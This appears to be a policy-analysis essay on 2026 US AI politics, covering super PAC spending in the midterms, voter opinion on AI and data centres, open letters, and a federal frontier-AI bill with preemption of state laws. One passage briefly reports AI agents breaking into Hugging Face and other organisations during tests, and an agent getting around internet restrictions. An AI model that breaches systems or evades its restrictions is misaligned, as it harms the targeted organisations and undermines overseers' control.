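The fundraising claims come from two Axios articles, *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) and *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). The post-election totals come from NDTV Profit, which attributes Public First's total to the group itself. In the last row, the Leading the Future figure is Citation Needed's count, and the Public First figure is the sum of $18.49 million from Transformer's *Jobs and Democracy PAC* (2026) and $7.88 million from Transformer's *Defending Our Values PAC* (2026).

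By its own account, Public First seems to have spent more on the midterms than Leading the Future, but Leading the Future spent about 40 percent more on messages that openly backed or opposed federal candidates. Spending by Public First's non-profit probably makes up most of the nearly $37 million gap between the group's claim and the FEC records. NOTUS explains that non-profits can run "issue ads" praising or criticising a candidate's record on AI. If the ads avoid phrases such as "vote for" and "defeat", the non-profits only have to report the total they raised to the tax authorities once a year.

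Scott Wiener's election supports this explanation. NDTV Profit lists him among the winners whom Public First helped, but neither of Public First's party arms reported spending on his race. Any help must have taken another form, such as advertisements from the non-profit.

Leading the Future's gap has several possible causes. The network spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, the Republican who won the Florida governor's race, and FEC totals do not include state races. Think Big had spent $23.1 million by mid-October, at least $4.3 million more than its independent expenditures. Some payments went through new Delaware companies, which makes it harder to see what the money bought. NDTV Profit describes the $140 million as money committed, and it may have included Brockman's withdrawn donation.

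Trackers also give different figures for the same race. Citation Needed puts Public First's spending on Bores at $13.2 million, while Transformer puts it at $15 million. This gap explains why Sledge's total for both networks in the race is $21.3 million, while Transformer's figures add up to $23.2 million. Transformer's *About This Tracker* says that it replaces early reports with corrected ones, so the trackers may differ because they handle corrections differently. The $79 million total that circulated after the election is larger than the two networks' combined independent expenditures because it covers AI super PACs generally.

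### The November results

Ten of the 17 congressional candidates whom Public First supported won. Leading the Future supported 48 candidates, of whom 41 had won and two were in undecided races when NDTV Profit reported the results. One of those two, the Republican Cindy Hyde-Smith, lost Mississippi's Senate race to the Democrat Scott Colom, as PBS News' *Scott Colom wins Senate election in Mississippi* (2026) reported on 11 November. NDTV Profit did not name the other undecided race, so Leading the Future's final count is either 41 or 42 winners.

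A success rate of more than 85 percent, compared with Public First's 59 percent, is weak evidence of influence. If a committee backed 40 candidates who each had a 98 percent chance of winning and eight who each had a 40 percent chance, it could expect about 42 of the 48 to win even if its money had no effect.

Leading the Future backed many likely winners. Transformer's *What the first AI elections tell us* describes two Texas Republicans, Chris Gober and Jessica Steinmann, who had President Trump's endorsement and won their primaries outright. American Mission spent nearly $750,000 on Gober and more than $500,000 on Steinmann, though neither race was close. Sledge calculated in late October that only 5 percent of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races.

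White's tracker, *Election results*, separates competitive races from those in which a committee backed the favourite. Leading the Future did badly in the competitive races. It and Building the Future spent between $4 million and $5.2 million, depending on the count, supporting Senator Darline Graham of South Carolina, a state that Trump had won by 18 points. She lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline". American Mission also spent more than $500,000 each on Laurie Buckhout in North Carolina and Aaron Flint in Montana, and both lost.

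It was a very good year for Democrats, so these defeats do not show that AI money repelled voters. According to a Fortune count cited in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026), most Republicans backed by either network lost in the closest races. If support from Leading the Future had been the main problem, Public First's Republicans should have done noticeably better.

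The networks supported opposite sides in Florida's 25th district. Public First's Republican arm spent about $857,000 supporting Scott Singer and $740,000 opposing another Republican, Daniel Franzese. Leading the Future spent about $310,000 supporting the Democratic incumbent, Jared Moskowitz, who beat Singer in November. Moskowitz won with less support from AI committees, but he was an incumbent in a strong year for his party, so the race is not a clean test of the effect of their spending.

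Winning candidates may not do what their backers want. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat, received $1.13 million in support from Leading the Future and then called for "federal guardrails to make sure this technology happens carefully and transparently". That could describe the light federal framework the network wants or something much stricter. Donalds more clearly went against the network by supporting state AI rules that its donors oppose.

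Money spent on a safe seat could still be useful, because the winner may serve for decades and give the political committee access. NDTV Profit points out that access can help an industry stop a bill or win concessions. This influence would appear in amendments and legislative committee votes from January 2027, so the election results cannot confirm it or rule it out.

### Did legislators back away from AI?

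Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, quoted in Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'*, says Leading the Future wanted to "intimidate [lawmakers] into not sticking their necks out" on AI safety. Thomas, of the Guardrails Alliance, said the industry was treating Bores as a defector and warning others like him. Leading the Future says it was building support for "pro-innovation champions". But virtually all of the $8.2 million it spent attacking federal candidates was aimed at Bores, which fits the critics' interpretation.

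Several politicians continued to support AI regulation despite Bores's defeat. Doug Fiefia, the Utah Republican whose transparency bill the White House opposed, criticised AI super PACs during his campaign for the state Senate. He won his June race and told Axios he would keep working on the same issues. Manny Rutinel made his record on state AI laws central to his campaign for Congress in Colorado and won in November. Illinois's governor signed the state's audit law in July, weeks after Bores lost. Later that month, Representatives Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, though its original ceiling on state rules was close to what Leading the Future wanted.

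Some of these people had less to fear than Bores. The pressure on Fiefia came mainly from the White House, and a Colorado Democrat facing a Republican incumbent in a Democratic year could expect plenty of other help. Alex Jacquez, a former Biden adviser now at the progressive group Groundwork Collective, thinks members of Congress will be "much more frightened of being on the wrong side of voters" than of pro-AI spending. Voter opinion would explain why Fairshake's method worked less well for AI. Few voters had strong feelings about crypto, so a legislator who gave way to the industry risked little, but in the November exit polls most voters called AI and data centres an important factor in their vote.

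However, looking only at legislators who spoke up would miss those who were deterred. A state senator who hopes to run for Congress and decides against introducing an AI bill will rarely say why. A fair test would compare legislators likely to seek higher office with similar colleagues who are not, counting their AI bills and speeches before and after August 2025. Nobody seems to have published such a comparison. The visible cases rule out a general retreat from AI regulation, but deterrence may still have kept a few bills from being introduced.

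Heavy spending by both networks could also have made candidates avoid the subject of AI. A candidate with no position on AI gives neither side a reason to attack and may even get help, since many of the candidates Leading the Future backed had little record on AI. The advertisements could also be about other issues. Green complained about AI-funded messages on health care. Such messages would let a committee punish a candidate for an AI bill without starting a debate about AI.

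In public, many Democrats attacked the technology industry, and Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia mentioned human extinction in his victory speech. However, much of the talk was about data centres, and candidates can please local voters on that subject without discussing audits or federal preemption. Candidates may have avoided those harder questions while talking about AI more than ever. Nobody appears to have compared campaign speeches or advertisements closely enough to tell.

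Miller and colleagues report that, after fighting each other in several primaries, both networks largely stopped supporting candidates directly in most general elections. Observers who spoke to Sledge thought the industry had realised how unpopular it was. In October even Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that AI money in politics was clearly not working. But the withdrawal was not necessarily an admission of failure, because safe seats are also a sensible investment for donors who want access more than a change in who holds power. The Guardrails Alliance continued its attacks, spending more than $1 million each against Flint and Jimmy Gomez, a California Democrat, both of whom lost. Leading the Future still had just over $20 million after the election, enough to repeat its campaign against Bores twice.

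## Public opinion, protest and open letters

Fairshake could frighten legislators over crypto because few voters cared about it. Until recently, few voters cared much about AI regulation either. Large majorities of Americans told pollsters they wanted it, but Congress passed no general law. Majority support in a poll puts little pressure on a legislator unless some supporters would change their vote over the issue.

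### Why a majority can want a law and not get it

The salience of an issue is separate from the direction of people's opinion (which side they take) and its intensity (how strongly they feel). A nurse may feel strongly that the government should test AI models, but the issue has little salience for her if she chooses her senator based on the cost of rent.

Suppose 70,000 of a district's 100,000 voters favour a safety rule and 30,000 oppose it. If 1 percent of the supporters and 5 percent of the opponents would switch their vote over it, a legislator loses 700 votes by opposing the rule and 1,500 by backing it, and so does better by siding with the minority. The two losses become equal only when about 2.1 percent of the supporters would switch, so a small rise in salience among supporters can matter more than another ten points of agreement.

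In *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), the political scientist Pepper Culpepper studied French, German, Dutch and Japanese rules on hostile takeovers, in which someone buys a company against its managers' wishes. Managers usually got the rules they wanted while the public paid little attention, because they could lobby and because politicians and journalists deferred to their expertise on a technical subject. Both advantages shrink once voters are watching, as Culpepper found with executive pay, which angered the public.

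In *The Semisovereign People* (1960), E. E. Schattschneider compared politics to a street fight that the crowd can join. The losing side has a reason to involve the bystanders, while the winning side wants them to stay out. The bystanders also bring their own quarrels, so a wider conflict may turn into a fight about something else.

The failed moratorium on state AI laws fits both accounts. It passed the House almost unnoticed and failed in the Senate once governors, unions and broadcasters had come out against it. But whether to keep or drop a ban is a simple question. Voters are unlikely ever to follow an argument about who counts as a qualified auditor, so that part of a safety law can escape public attention even when AI is in the news every day.

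### What people choose between safety and innovation

Most polls on AI rules ask whether people want them, and respondents can agree without giving anything up. For *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) surveyed 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States in December 2025. Each person instead had to choose between imaginary proposals for regulating AI, presented in nine pairs, with three pairs each on the workplace, policing and warfare.

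The researchers randomly varied whether each proposal aimed to protect people from AI harms or to strengthen innovation, whether governments or technology firms wrote it, and whether it applied nationally or internationally. This randomization allowed them to measure how much each feature changed the likelihood that people would choose a proposal.

Across all seven countries, aiming at safety raised the likelihood that people chose a proposal by 12.5 percentage points. Government authorship and international scope each added about 3 points. The safety figure slightly understates the preference, because both proposals had the same purpose in about 43 percent of pairs. When one proposal aimed at safety and the other at innovation, people chose safety about 61 percent of the time, a clear majority but a smaller one than most polls on AI regulation report.

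The table gives the effects by country, in percentage points. An asterisk marks an effect too small to distinguish reliably from chance.

| Country | Safety over innovation | Government over firms | International over national |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 22.2 | 5.2 | 3.4 |
| Germany | 21.0 | 5.7 | 4.2 |
| United States | 16.8 | 2.8 | 0.4* |
| South Africa | 14.2 | −3.0* | 7.0 |
| Brazil | 9.3 | −2.6 | 4.6 |
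| India | 3.0* | 1.6* | 5.4 |
| China | 1.3* | 10.5 | −4.0 |

Americans care more about safety than the average respondent does. In the pooled results, the combination closest to current American policy (innovation first, self-regulation, national rules) was the least popular of the eight. Left-right ideology made little difference to any of these choices. People who saw AI as risky or unpredictable leaned further towards safety.

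Lundgren and Tallberg also compared 1,632 "elite" respondents, who had a high level of education, a high income and a professional or managerial job, with 6,446 who had none of these. The effect of safety was 8.5 points smaller among the elite group, so these respondents were more willing to let regulation serve innovation. But their preference for government over company authority was 8.6 points stronger, and support for regulation in general rises with education and income.

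The study is too limited to establish that this result explains why legislatures lag behind the public, even though most legislators would fall into the elite group. The comparison did not require anyone to be a policymaker, and the researchers had not planned it before they collected the data. The experiment also did not cover frontier models or catastrophic risk, and it measured what people prefer when asked, but not whether they would vote on the issue.

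### How much voters cared in 2026

In March 2026, an analyst at the consultancy Eurasia Group expected AI to be "background music" in the midterms, amplifying economic worries without becoming the main campaign issue. GZERO Media's *AI will be on the ballot in the 2026 midterms* (2026) quotes him alongside a poll in which only 26 percent of voters viewed AI positively. Voters' unfavorable view of AI was already clear by then, and his forecast concerned how much the issue would matter in the campaign.

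Pew Research Center's *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (2026) reported in October that 44 percent of registered voters called AI very important to their vote. AI ranked eleventh of 16 issues, just behind gun policy and far behind the economy, at 84 percent. Supporters of the two parties worry about AI at similar rates, but Democratic supporters were 20 points more likely to call it very important.

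When Pew asked voters separately about data centres, 61 percent disliked political leaders who supported building them nearby, while 8 percent liked such leaders. A year earlier, Goldman (2025) had reported in *The under-the-radar factor that helped Democrats win* that 44 percent of Americans would welcome a data centre near them. No exit polls covered the subject then, but in November 2026 exit polls, 76 percent of voters said they would oppose a data centre in their community. The questions differ, so the size of the change is uncertain, but opposition clearly grew.

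The election's most quoted number on AI also came from the exit polls. *Voters fiercely reject data centers* (Nazzaro and Frazin) reports that 23 percent of voters in the NBC News exit poll called data centres "crucial" to their vote for Congress and another 33 percent called them a major factor. The Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections* gives the same total, 56 percent, but describes the subject as "AI and data centers". CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that "AI data centers" were a major factor for over half of voters.

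The Standard's *Top takeaways from the US midterm elections* explains that the polling firm SSRS ran the exit polls for a group of news organisations, so these are not three separate confirmations. NPR's *Here's how some key demographic groups voted in the midterms* (2026) reports a sample of tens of thousands of voters, with a margin of error of 0.6 points for the whole sample. With a sample that large, the wording of the questions matters far more than random error.

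The question combined AI with data centres, so the 56 percent of voters who gave weight to the issue may have had either or both in mind. It doesn't show how many would have said the same about AI models alone, and the share moved by the risk of an AI catastrophe could be anywhere from zero to 56 percent. It also doesn't record which side voters were on, since a builder who hopes for work on a data centre could also call the issue crucial. Only the separate question about local construction shows majority opposition.

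Voters could also name as many major factors as they liked. Nearly nine in ten named the cost of living, and about the same share named government corruption (CBS News, 2026). When voters had to pick a single issue, the most common choice was the economy, followed by the state of democracy. CBS's longer explanation of how Democrats won is about the economy and President Trump, and does not mention AI.

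Some concern about AI seems connected to opposition to data centres. CBS News reported that voters who expected AI to do more harm than good opposed local data centres, while those who expected it to help society were more open to them. But the influence could run either way. People who fear AI may object to data centres, and people who have had problems with their electricity company may come to blame AI.

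### Data centre protests

Data centres help organisers widen the conflict over AI, in Schattschneider's sense, because people who would never attend a meeting about AI risk will attend one about a data centre planned near their home. Data centres affect particular places and use water and power that other people also pay for, while hardly anyone encounters a frontier model's safety plan in daily life.

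The issue first entered elections through electricity bills. In November 2025 Georgia Democrats unseated two Republicans on the commission that regulates the state's utilities, after Georgia Power had raised its rates six times in two years. AP's *Voters’ Anger at High Electricity Bills and Data Centers* (2025) lists other causes of rising bills, including storm protection and grid modernisation. Voters could not easily separate these causes from the effect of data centres, and candidates had little reason to help them.

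A year later, 41 local measures to restrict data centres were on ballots in ten states, 21 of them in Ohio. They included outright bans, temporary moratoriums, limits on energy use and advisory votes. According to a count cited by The Free Press Journal, voters sided against the industry on all but one, in Harwood, North Dakota. Other trackers had different totals while counting continued. The results also overstate how widely opponents would win, since measures mostly reach the ballot in places where opponents have already organised.

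State politicians also shifted position. Desjardins and Anderson report in *How data centers became a major issue in the midterms* that in August 2026 Texas became the second state to pause data centre construction. The year before, Governor Greg Abbott had said Texas would be the "epicenter of AI development". Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, then found that the state was still issuing some permits, and officials shut down the automatic system that issued them. Abbott still lost in November to a Democrat who said the pause existed in name only.

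The protests probably caused most of this. A ballot measure against construction links a campaign to its result about as directly as politics allows, and Abbott had no obvious reason other than the voters to reverse himself in an election year. The effect on who won is much harder to establish. *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (Talking Points Memo, 2026) reports an August survey of 1,000 adults in which opponents of data centres were more likely to plan to vote Democratic, even after controlling for party, ideology and demographics. Some of those opponents may have turned against data centres because the candidate they already liked had done so.

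The same survey is the best available clue to whether this movement wants frontier safety rules. Asked to explain their views in their own words, 28 percent of respondents mentioned the environment, 15 percent the effect on their quality of life and 10 percent utility costs. Thirteen percent expressed distrust of AI or the industry, including one who wanted AI "proven safe before any massive full scale deployment" and would be a likely supporter of a campaign for testing. Most of the others raised concerns that a quieter, cleaner building with its own power supply would address.

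Protesters may differ from people who answer surveys, and nobody seems to have polled them on audits or incident reports. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI told Nazzaro and Frazin that data centres represent a wider fear of losing jobs to AI and the corruption of "Big Tech oligarchs". Steinhauser campaigns for AI safety, so he has an interest in seeing the protests this way. The residents protesting in Kenilworth, New Jersey, were mostly concerned about their own data centre.

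A local ban also does little to make a model safer, since analysts expect some projects to move to other states and the demand for computing power to continue. The movement gives safety advocates a large audience, but it formed over different concerns, which are easy to satisfy separately. If a federal law preempted every state rule on catastrophic risk but included an exemption like the one for data centres in President Trump's December 2025 order, a town could keep its moratorium and would have no reason of its own to fight the law.

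### Letters from experts and public figures

Open letters rely on the authority of their signers rather than on voter numbers. A legislator who cannot judge whether AI might escape human control can at least see who believes it might. A signature is more informative when signing goes against the signer's interests, so a warning about AI is most persuasive when people who sell AI sign it.

The pause proposed in the March 2023 open letter did not happen, and Elon Musk, who signed the letter, founded xAI the same year. That May, the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement, signed by Altman, Amodei and Hassabis, that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The statement contained no specific proposals.

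About a week after the statement, British prime minister Rishi Sunak announced an international summit on AI safety, held at Bletchley Park that November. Just before the summit, President Biden signed an executive order requiring developers of the largest models to share safety test results with the government. President Trump revoked the order when he returned to office. The statement is unlikely to have prompted the summit, since Sunak had met the same three company heads six days before it appeared, and officials had been thinking about AI since ChatGPT's release in November 2022. But the statement probably did make extinction a respectable topic within government.

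The October 2025 statement called for a prohibition on superintelligence, a demand later repeated in the Pro-Human AI Declaration. It lacked the company heads who had signed in 2023 but otherwise drew a much wider group, from the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio to Steve Bannon and Prince Harry. The bill from Sanders and Casar would partly meet the demand, but Congress has not passed it. Seven weeks after the statement, Trump signed his order against state AI laws.

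The vaguer statement preceded more action than the specific one, but the governments receiving them were too different for this to show that vague statements work better. In 2023 the British and American governments were looking for something to do about AI, and a warning gave them a reason to act. By late 2025 the White House was trying to remove rules. A letter can help a politician who is already inclined to act, but there is little sign in either case that it changed the mind of one who wasn't.

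### Letters from employees, and the incidents of 2026

Employees of AI companies know things that outside experts have to guess, such as how an unreleased model behaves and whether a deadline cut its testing short. They also risk their jobs by speaking out. Unlike other signatories, they have some power over the company because it cannot easily replace them.

Employee pressure works best when the employer can grant the request. In 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a contract to help the Pentagon analyse drone footage, and some resigned. Google decided not to renew the contract. In 2026 objections from OpenAI's staff stopped Greg Brockman's second donation to the super PAC Leading the Future, but the staff had no similar influence over its other donors. By contrast, when more than 100 current and former employees of leading AI companies asked Governor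 Newsom to sign SB 1047 in September 2024, he vetoed it the same month.

"Pacing the Frontier", an employees' letter of July 2026, had more than 1,100 signatures at launch, far more than the letter on SB 1047. Within ten weeks some of the companies were talking in the same terms. In August OpenAI announced that it had paused part of its training for two weeks. Amodei's September essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", proposed outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry coordination on the speed of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the outside evaluators, and Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Both companies have a commercial interest in limits on pace that also bind their rivals.

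Security breaches by AI models are a strong alternative to the letter as an explanation for these developments. In the same month, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its own models had breached three organisations during badly configured security tests. Those accounts could have led engineers, and chief executives worried about lawsuits, to want a slower pace even without the letter.

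The incidents explain the pauses better than the letter does. The companies stopped the kinds of training and testing that had gone wrong, and when OpenAI halted more work in September, its report cited an agent that had got around internet restrictions on 20 September. A general appeal from employees would not explain why the companies stopped that work in particular, or why they did so then. The incidents are a weaker explanation for the promises about evaluators and coordination, because a company can repair a faulty test without inviting outsiders in. The letter may have influenced those promises, if only by showing managers how many of their staff would welcome them. Amodei's title echoes the letter's, which suggests that the letter at least influenced the wording. Internal records of who decided what, and when, would settle the matter, but the companies have not published them.

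The incidents explain much less of what happened outside the companies. Voters in Georgia had revolted over electricity bills eight months before the break-in at Hugging Face, and people surveyed in August 2026 talked about water and noise far more than about rogue agents. In Congress, Representatives Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act a week after Hugging Face disclosed the attack, but their work on federal AI legislation began before the disclosure, and they had released a first draft in early June.

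## Why a coalition that can block a bill may be unable to pass one

That first draft, the Great American AI Act, combined independent audits of frontier developers with a three-year freeze on state laws about AI development. Unions, state legislators and prominent safety groups rejected it, and it never came to a vote in Congress. The opponents could reject it without agreeing on an alternative, but to pass their own law they would have needed a text that all of them, and many people outside their alliance, could accept.

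### Three groups and four bills

Suppose a safety organisation, a union and a child-safety group each score bills relative to current law, which they score as 0. Companies will accept new federal protections on one group's subject only if the bill also overrides state AI laws on the other groups' subjects, so each group's favourite bill harms its partners.

| Bill | Safety organisation | Union | Child-safety group |
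|---|---|---|---|
| On offer: weak audits, all state AI laws overridden | −1 | −3 | −4 |
| Strong audits, state laws on jobs and chatbots overridden | 6 | −2 | −1 |
| Job protections, state laws on audits and chatbots overridden | −1 | 5 | −2 |
| Chatbot rules for children, state laws on audits and jobs overridden | −2 | −1 | 5 |

All three groups oppose the proposed bill, so they can campaign against it together. But none of their favourite bills can replace it, because each has one supporter and two opponents. Current law therefore stays in force, even though every group prefers some other bill to it.

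The groups could still strike a bargain. If Congress passed all three favourite bills as one package and the scores added up, the safety organisation would gain 3 and its partners 2 each. But each group would have to give up its state laws and trust the others to defend its part of the package until the final vote. Companies that could tolerate audits might also fight a package that regulated jobs and chatbots as well.

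Congressional procedure makes such bargains harder, because a bill's supporters have to win at every stage and its opponents at only one.

### What the draft asked of developers

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), the discussion draft by Representatives Obernolte and Trahan, has the same computing threshold as California's SB 53 and a very similar definition of catastrophic risk. It covers developers with more than $50 million in yearly revenue, and its heaviest duties start at $500 million.

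According to DLA Piper, all covered developers would have to publish transparency reports and report critical safety incidents to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. Large developers would also have to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk and hire an auditor licensed by CAISI. Audits would take place twice a year and whenever CAISI's director requested one. An auditor who found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer it to the attorney general.

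The auditors would judge whether a developer's safeguards were adequate, as well as whether it had obeyed the law. Under the draft, safeguards are adequate if they ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Read literally, this standard is quite permissive. A 1 percent chance of a disaster costing $1 trillion has an expected cost of $10 billion, so a model with $11 billion in expected benefits could pass.

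In *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), Charlie Bullock, who also co-wrote the legal analysis of the 2025 exemptions, calls the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety so far. He argues that the federal government can do things the states can't. Illinois's audit law relies on general phrases such as "best practices" and lets companies choose and pay their auditors, so he expects auditors to compete by being undemanding. CAISI could write detailed rules on conflicts of interest and revoke a bad auditor's licence. Commerce could also set a minimum standard for the quality of safety plans. Bullock says that xAI complies with California's law by publishing a plan that describes its practices only in general terms.

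He also finds gaps in the draft. CAISI could penalise a company for failing to hire an auditor or withholding records, but the draft does not clearly let it force a company to fix what the auditor finds. Whistleblower protection covers only reports of federal law violations, so an employee who reported a dangerous but legal experiment would not be protected. Much would depend on Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who has been sceptical of AI safety concerns.

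### Which state laws it would displace

The draft would override state laws "specifically regulating the development" of any AI model. Development means what a developer does before release, such as training and fine-tuning a model and deciding whether it is safe enough to release. The draft exempts laws of general applicability and rules on what happens after release.

Supporters describe this clause as narrow. *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*, from the centre-right policy institute American Action Forum, concludes that it largely preserves state authority over consumer applications. Bullock expects a wider effect because few companies can change how a chatbot behaves without changing how they train it. A court could treat a state law that addresses only the company operating a chatbot as a rule about development if the company can comply only by retraining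 the model.

Bullock's evidence is how courts have read similar clauses in other fields. In *National Meat Association v. Harris*, the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling certain pork because the ban in effect regulated slaughterhouses, which only federal law could do. Bullock acknowledges that the precedent is imperfect, because the preemption clauses in such cases were broader. No existing federal law uses the phrase "specifically regulating", so nobody can be sure how a court would read it.

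Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that Trahan's office has named some of the laws it expected the draft to displace. The table shows the office's list next to the lawyers' readings.

| State law | Would the draft displace it? |
|---|---|
| Frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois | Yes, according to Trahan's office and Bullock; DLA Piper says it could |
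| California's AB 2013, on publishing summaries of training data | Yes, according to Trahan's office and Bullock |
| California's SB 942, on watermarks in AI content | In part, according to Trahan's office |
| Texas's TRAIGA, which bans developing AI intended to produce child sexual abuse material, among other things | Almost certainly, according to Bullock |
| Colorado's SB 189, the milder replacement for its law on algorithmic bias | Almost certainly, according to Bullock |
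| Some California privacy rules on automated decisions | Almost certainly, according to Bullock |
| Child-safety laws for chatbots, such as Idaho's | DLA Piper says no; Bullock says possibly |
| General privacy, consumer-protection and civil rights laws | No, according to Saxena |

Everyone agrees about the top and bottom rows, so the dispute is over the laws in between. That dispute matters a great deal to child-safety groups. Representative Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican who backed the draft, said it preserved the ability of states and parents to protect children. If Bullock is right, her claim is true of laws on how people use chatbots but not of laws on how companies build them.

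### Who rejected it and who wanted to repair it

The co-chairs of the House Democrats' commission on AI rejected the draft within hours. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) quotes them as saying it "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue". One co-chair was Ted Lieu of California, even though two of his own bills are among the 12 that DLA Piper lists as folded into the draft. Including legislators' proposals in a package evidently does not guarantee their support.

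The draft also included worker provisions that would have required companies to disclose when AI was a substantial factor in a mass layoff and the government to collect better data on jobs. MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws* quotes Liz Shuler, president of the AFL-CIO, saying she would applaud a serious effort to regulate dangerous AI but opposed any preemption of state authority over AI development. Her position left little room to trade preemption for audits, however good the audits were.

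On 16 June the 203 state legislators sent their letter against the three-year freeze. They warned that the technology industry would "almost certainly weaponize such a provision in court", according to Broadband Breakfast. Their concern was close to Bullock's. A vague clause gives companies grounds to sue even if its drafters meant it to be narrow.

Industry was divided. Hendrix lists two trade groups, the Business Software Alliance and the Information Technology Industry Council, among the supporters. But the law firm ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework* reports that many observers thought the draft was unlikely to pass, partly because some in industry opposed it. Companies that want uniform national rules may not want compulsory audits, so the draft's opponents included people on both sides of the argument over regulation.

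Bullock thought the draft would do more harm than good as written, but he wanted Congress to fix it. He proposed "one-to-one preemption", in which a federal law on audits, transparency and incident reporting would override only state frontier AI laws on the same subjects. He predicted that an overwhelming majority of the AI safety community, and other opponents such as child-safety advocates, would then support the bill or stop fighting it.

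Bullock also warned that doing nothing had a downside. On 12 June the Trump administration used export controls to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable 5 model, which in practice forced the company to withdraw the model from the public. The administration had lifted the controls by early July. In his view, the episode showed that without a law, officials would improvise restrictions with doubtful legal authority and no fair process for the company.

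### Leicht's argument about the alliance

Anton Leicht, the commentator who opposes a mass movement for AI safety, liked the draft and wanted safety advocates to take it more seriously. In *The Flood*, he argues that they had tied themselves to the alliance that defeated the 2025 moratorium. That alliance was good at blocking legislation because it was so broad, but he thinks most of its members, including unions, child-safety groups and populists, would never accept preemption in exchange for safety duties that matter little to them.

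In the example, a safety organisation with this problem could improve the proposed bill's audits until the bill was worth 4 to it, but the bill would still be worth −3 and −4 to its partners. The organisation would have to choose between the bill and its partners. If it chose the bill, those partners would have less reason to help it in the next fight.

Leicht's main evidence is an advertising campaign against Trahan by Americans for Responsible Innovation, the advocacy group connected to Public First. He reports that the advertisements did not mention the draft's safety duties. They attacked preemption and linked it to civil rights violations, murders and school shootings, and one ended with images of a candlelight vigil for dead children. Although it is a safety group, it had made its case entirely in its partners' terms. Brad Carson, who leads the group, used similar terms to defend state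 legislators, saying they had been fighting for families while Congress stalled.

Leicht concedes that this draft was never going to pass. He worries more that a member of Congress who cares about frontier safety but disagrees with unions on economic policy might see what happened to Trahan and keep quiet rather than support a compromise. The four colleagues who had joined Obernolte and Trahan in June also co-sponsored the FRONTIER Act in July, so the advertisements did not drive them away. But LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) still listed only those six sponsors in early September. That could mean the advertisements deterred others, or just that few members sign up to a technical bill shortly before an election.

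### Did waiting improve the terms?

Leicht says the safety groups' main reply to him is that time is on their side. They expect each federal offer to be better than the last because states will keep legislating and public attention to AI will keep growing. The bill's later versions support this expectation, at least on paper.

| | June draft | FRONTIER Act, July | Trahan's version, November |
|---|---|---|---|
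| State rules it blocks | Any law specifically regulating AI development | New duties on catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reporting | Only rules weaker than the federal ones |
| Audits | Twice a year for large developers | Yearly compliance audits, plus ongoing assessment of the very largest developers | Also covers AI systems that help build new models |
| Obernolte | Co-author | Co-author | Had not signed on by 1 December |

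The July bill would protect state laws on minors and most rules on how people use AI, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). This is close to the fix Bullock proposed. The bill's ban on "new" duties is confusing, because the summary says the ban targets the existing frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois.

In some ways the July bill was also stronger. The Secretary of Commerce could issue an emergency order suspending a model for 45 days on a preliminary finding of imminent catastrophic risk, or for 90 days, renewable, on a final one. Ignoring such an order could cost a developer $10 million per violation per day. In return, companies would be protected from any other federal official restricting a frontier model on those grounds. After the export controls on Fable 5, that protection would be valuable to Anthropic in particular.

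The change won over some critics. Nat Purser, who had concerns about the June draft, praised the narrower preemption and strong audits in a statement in Capitol Releases. Fathom (2026) also welcomed the bill, though it has a stake in this model of licensed auditors, which it developed and promotes. Fathom still wanted the government to be able to push companies to fix weaknesses before a catastrophe was imminent.

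This is evidence against the strongest version of Leicht's argument, since at least some critics would accept preemption in return for safety duties once preemption stopped threatening other causes. But the praise from nine organisations that Trahan's office published in July does not show that unions and child-safety groups had dropped their opposition. Waiting also may not have caused the improvement. Bullock reports that Trahan's office had already signalled that it might fix the whistleblower and audit provisions, as one would expect with a draft released for comment.

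How much risk safety groups should take for better terms depends on what they give up by waiting. Suppose the July bill is worth 5 to a safety organisation and the November version is worth 8. If the July bill is certain to pass, holding out makes sense only if the November version has more than a 62.5 percent chance of passing, ignoring any harm from delay. If the July bill has only a 20 percent chance, it is worth 1 on average, and the November version needs only a chance above 12.5 percent. Leicht's concession that the June draft could not pass therefore weakens his case that rejecting it gave up much, though not his point about discouraging future compromises.

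### State laws in force, and a ceiling that might last

Another reply to Leicht is that a federal bill is only a promise, while state laws already bind companies, as California's has since January 2026. But state laws offer less protection than this suggests, since Illinois's audits do not begin until 2028 and xAI's vague plan is apparently legal. States can also weaken their laws without any act of Congress, as Colorado did in May when it replaced its AI Act before a court had ruled on lawsuits from xAI and the Justice Department.

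Opponents of a ceiling also argue that it would be hard to remove. Bullock thinks losing existing frontier laws matters less than losing the laws that states would otherwise pass from 2027 to 2029, as AI grows more capable and its risks become harder to deny. Congress finds it so hard to legislate that a framework written in 2026 could stay in place long after it became inadequate.

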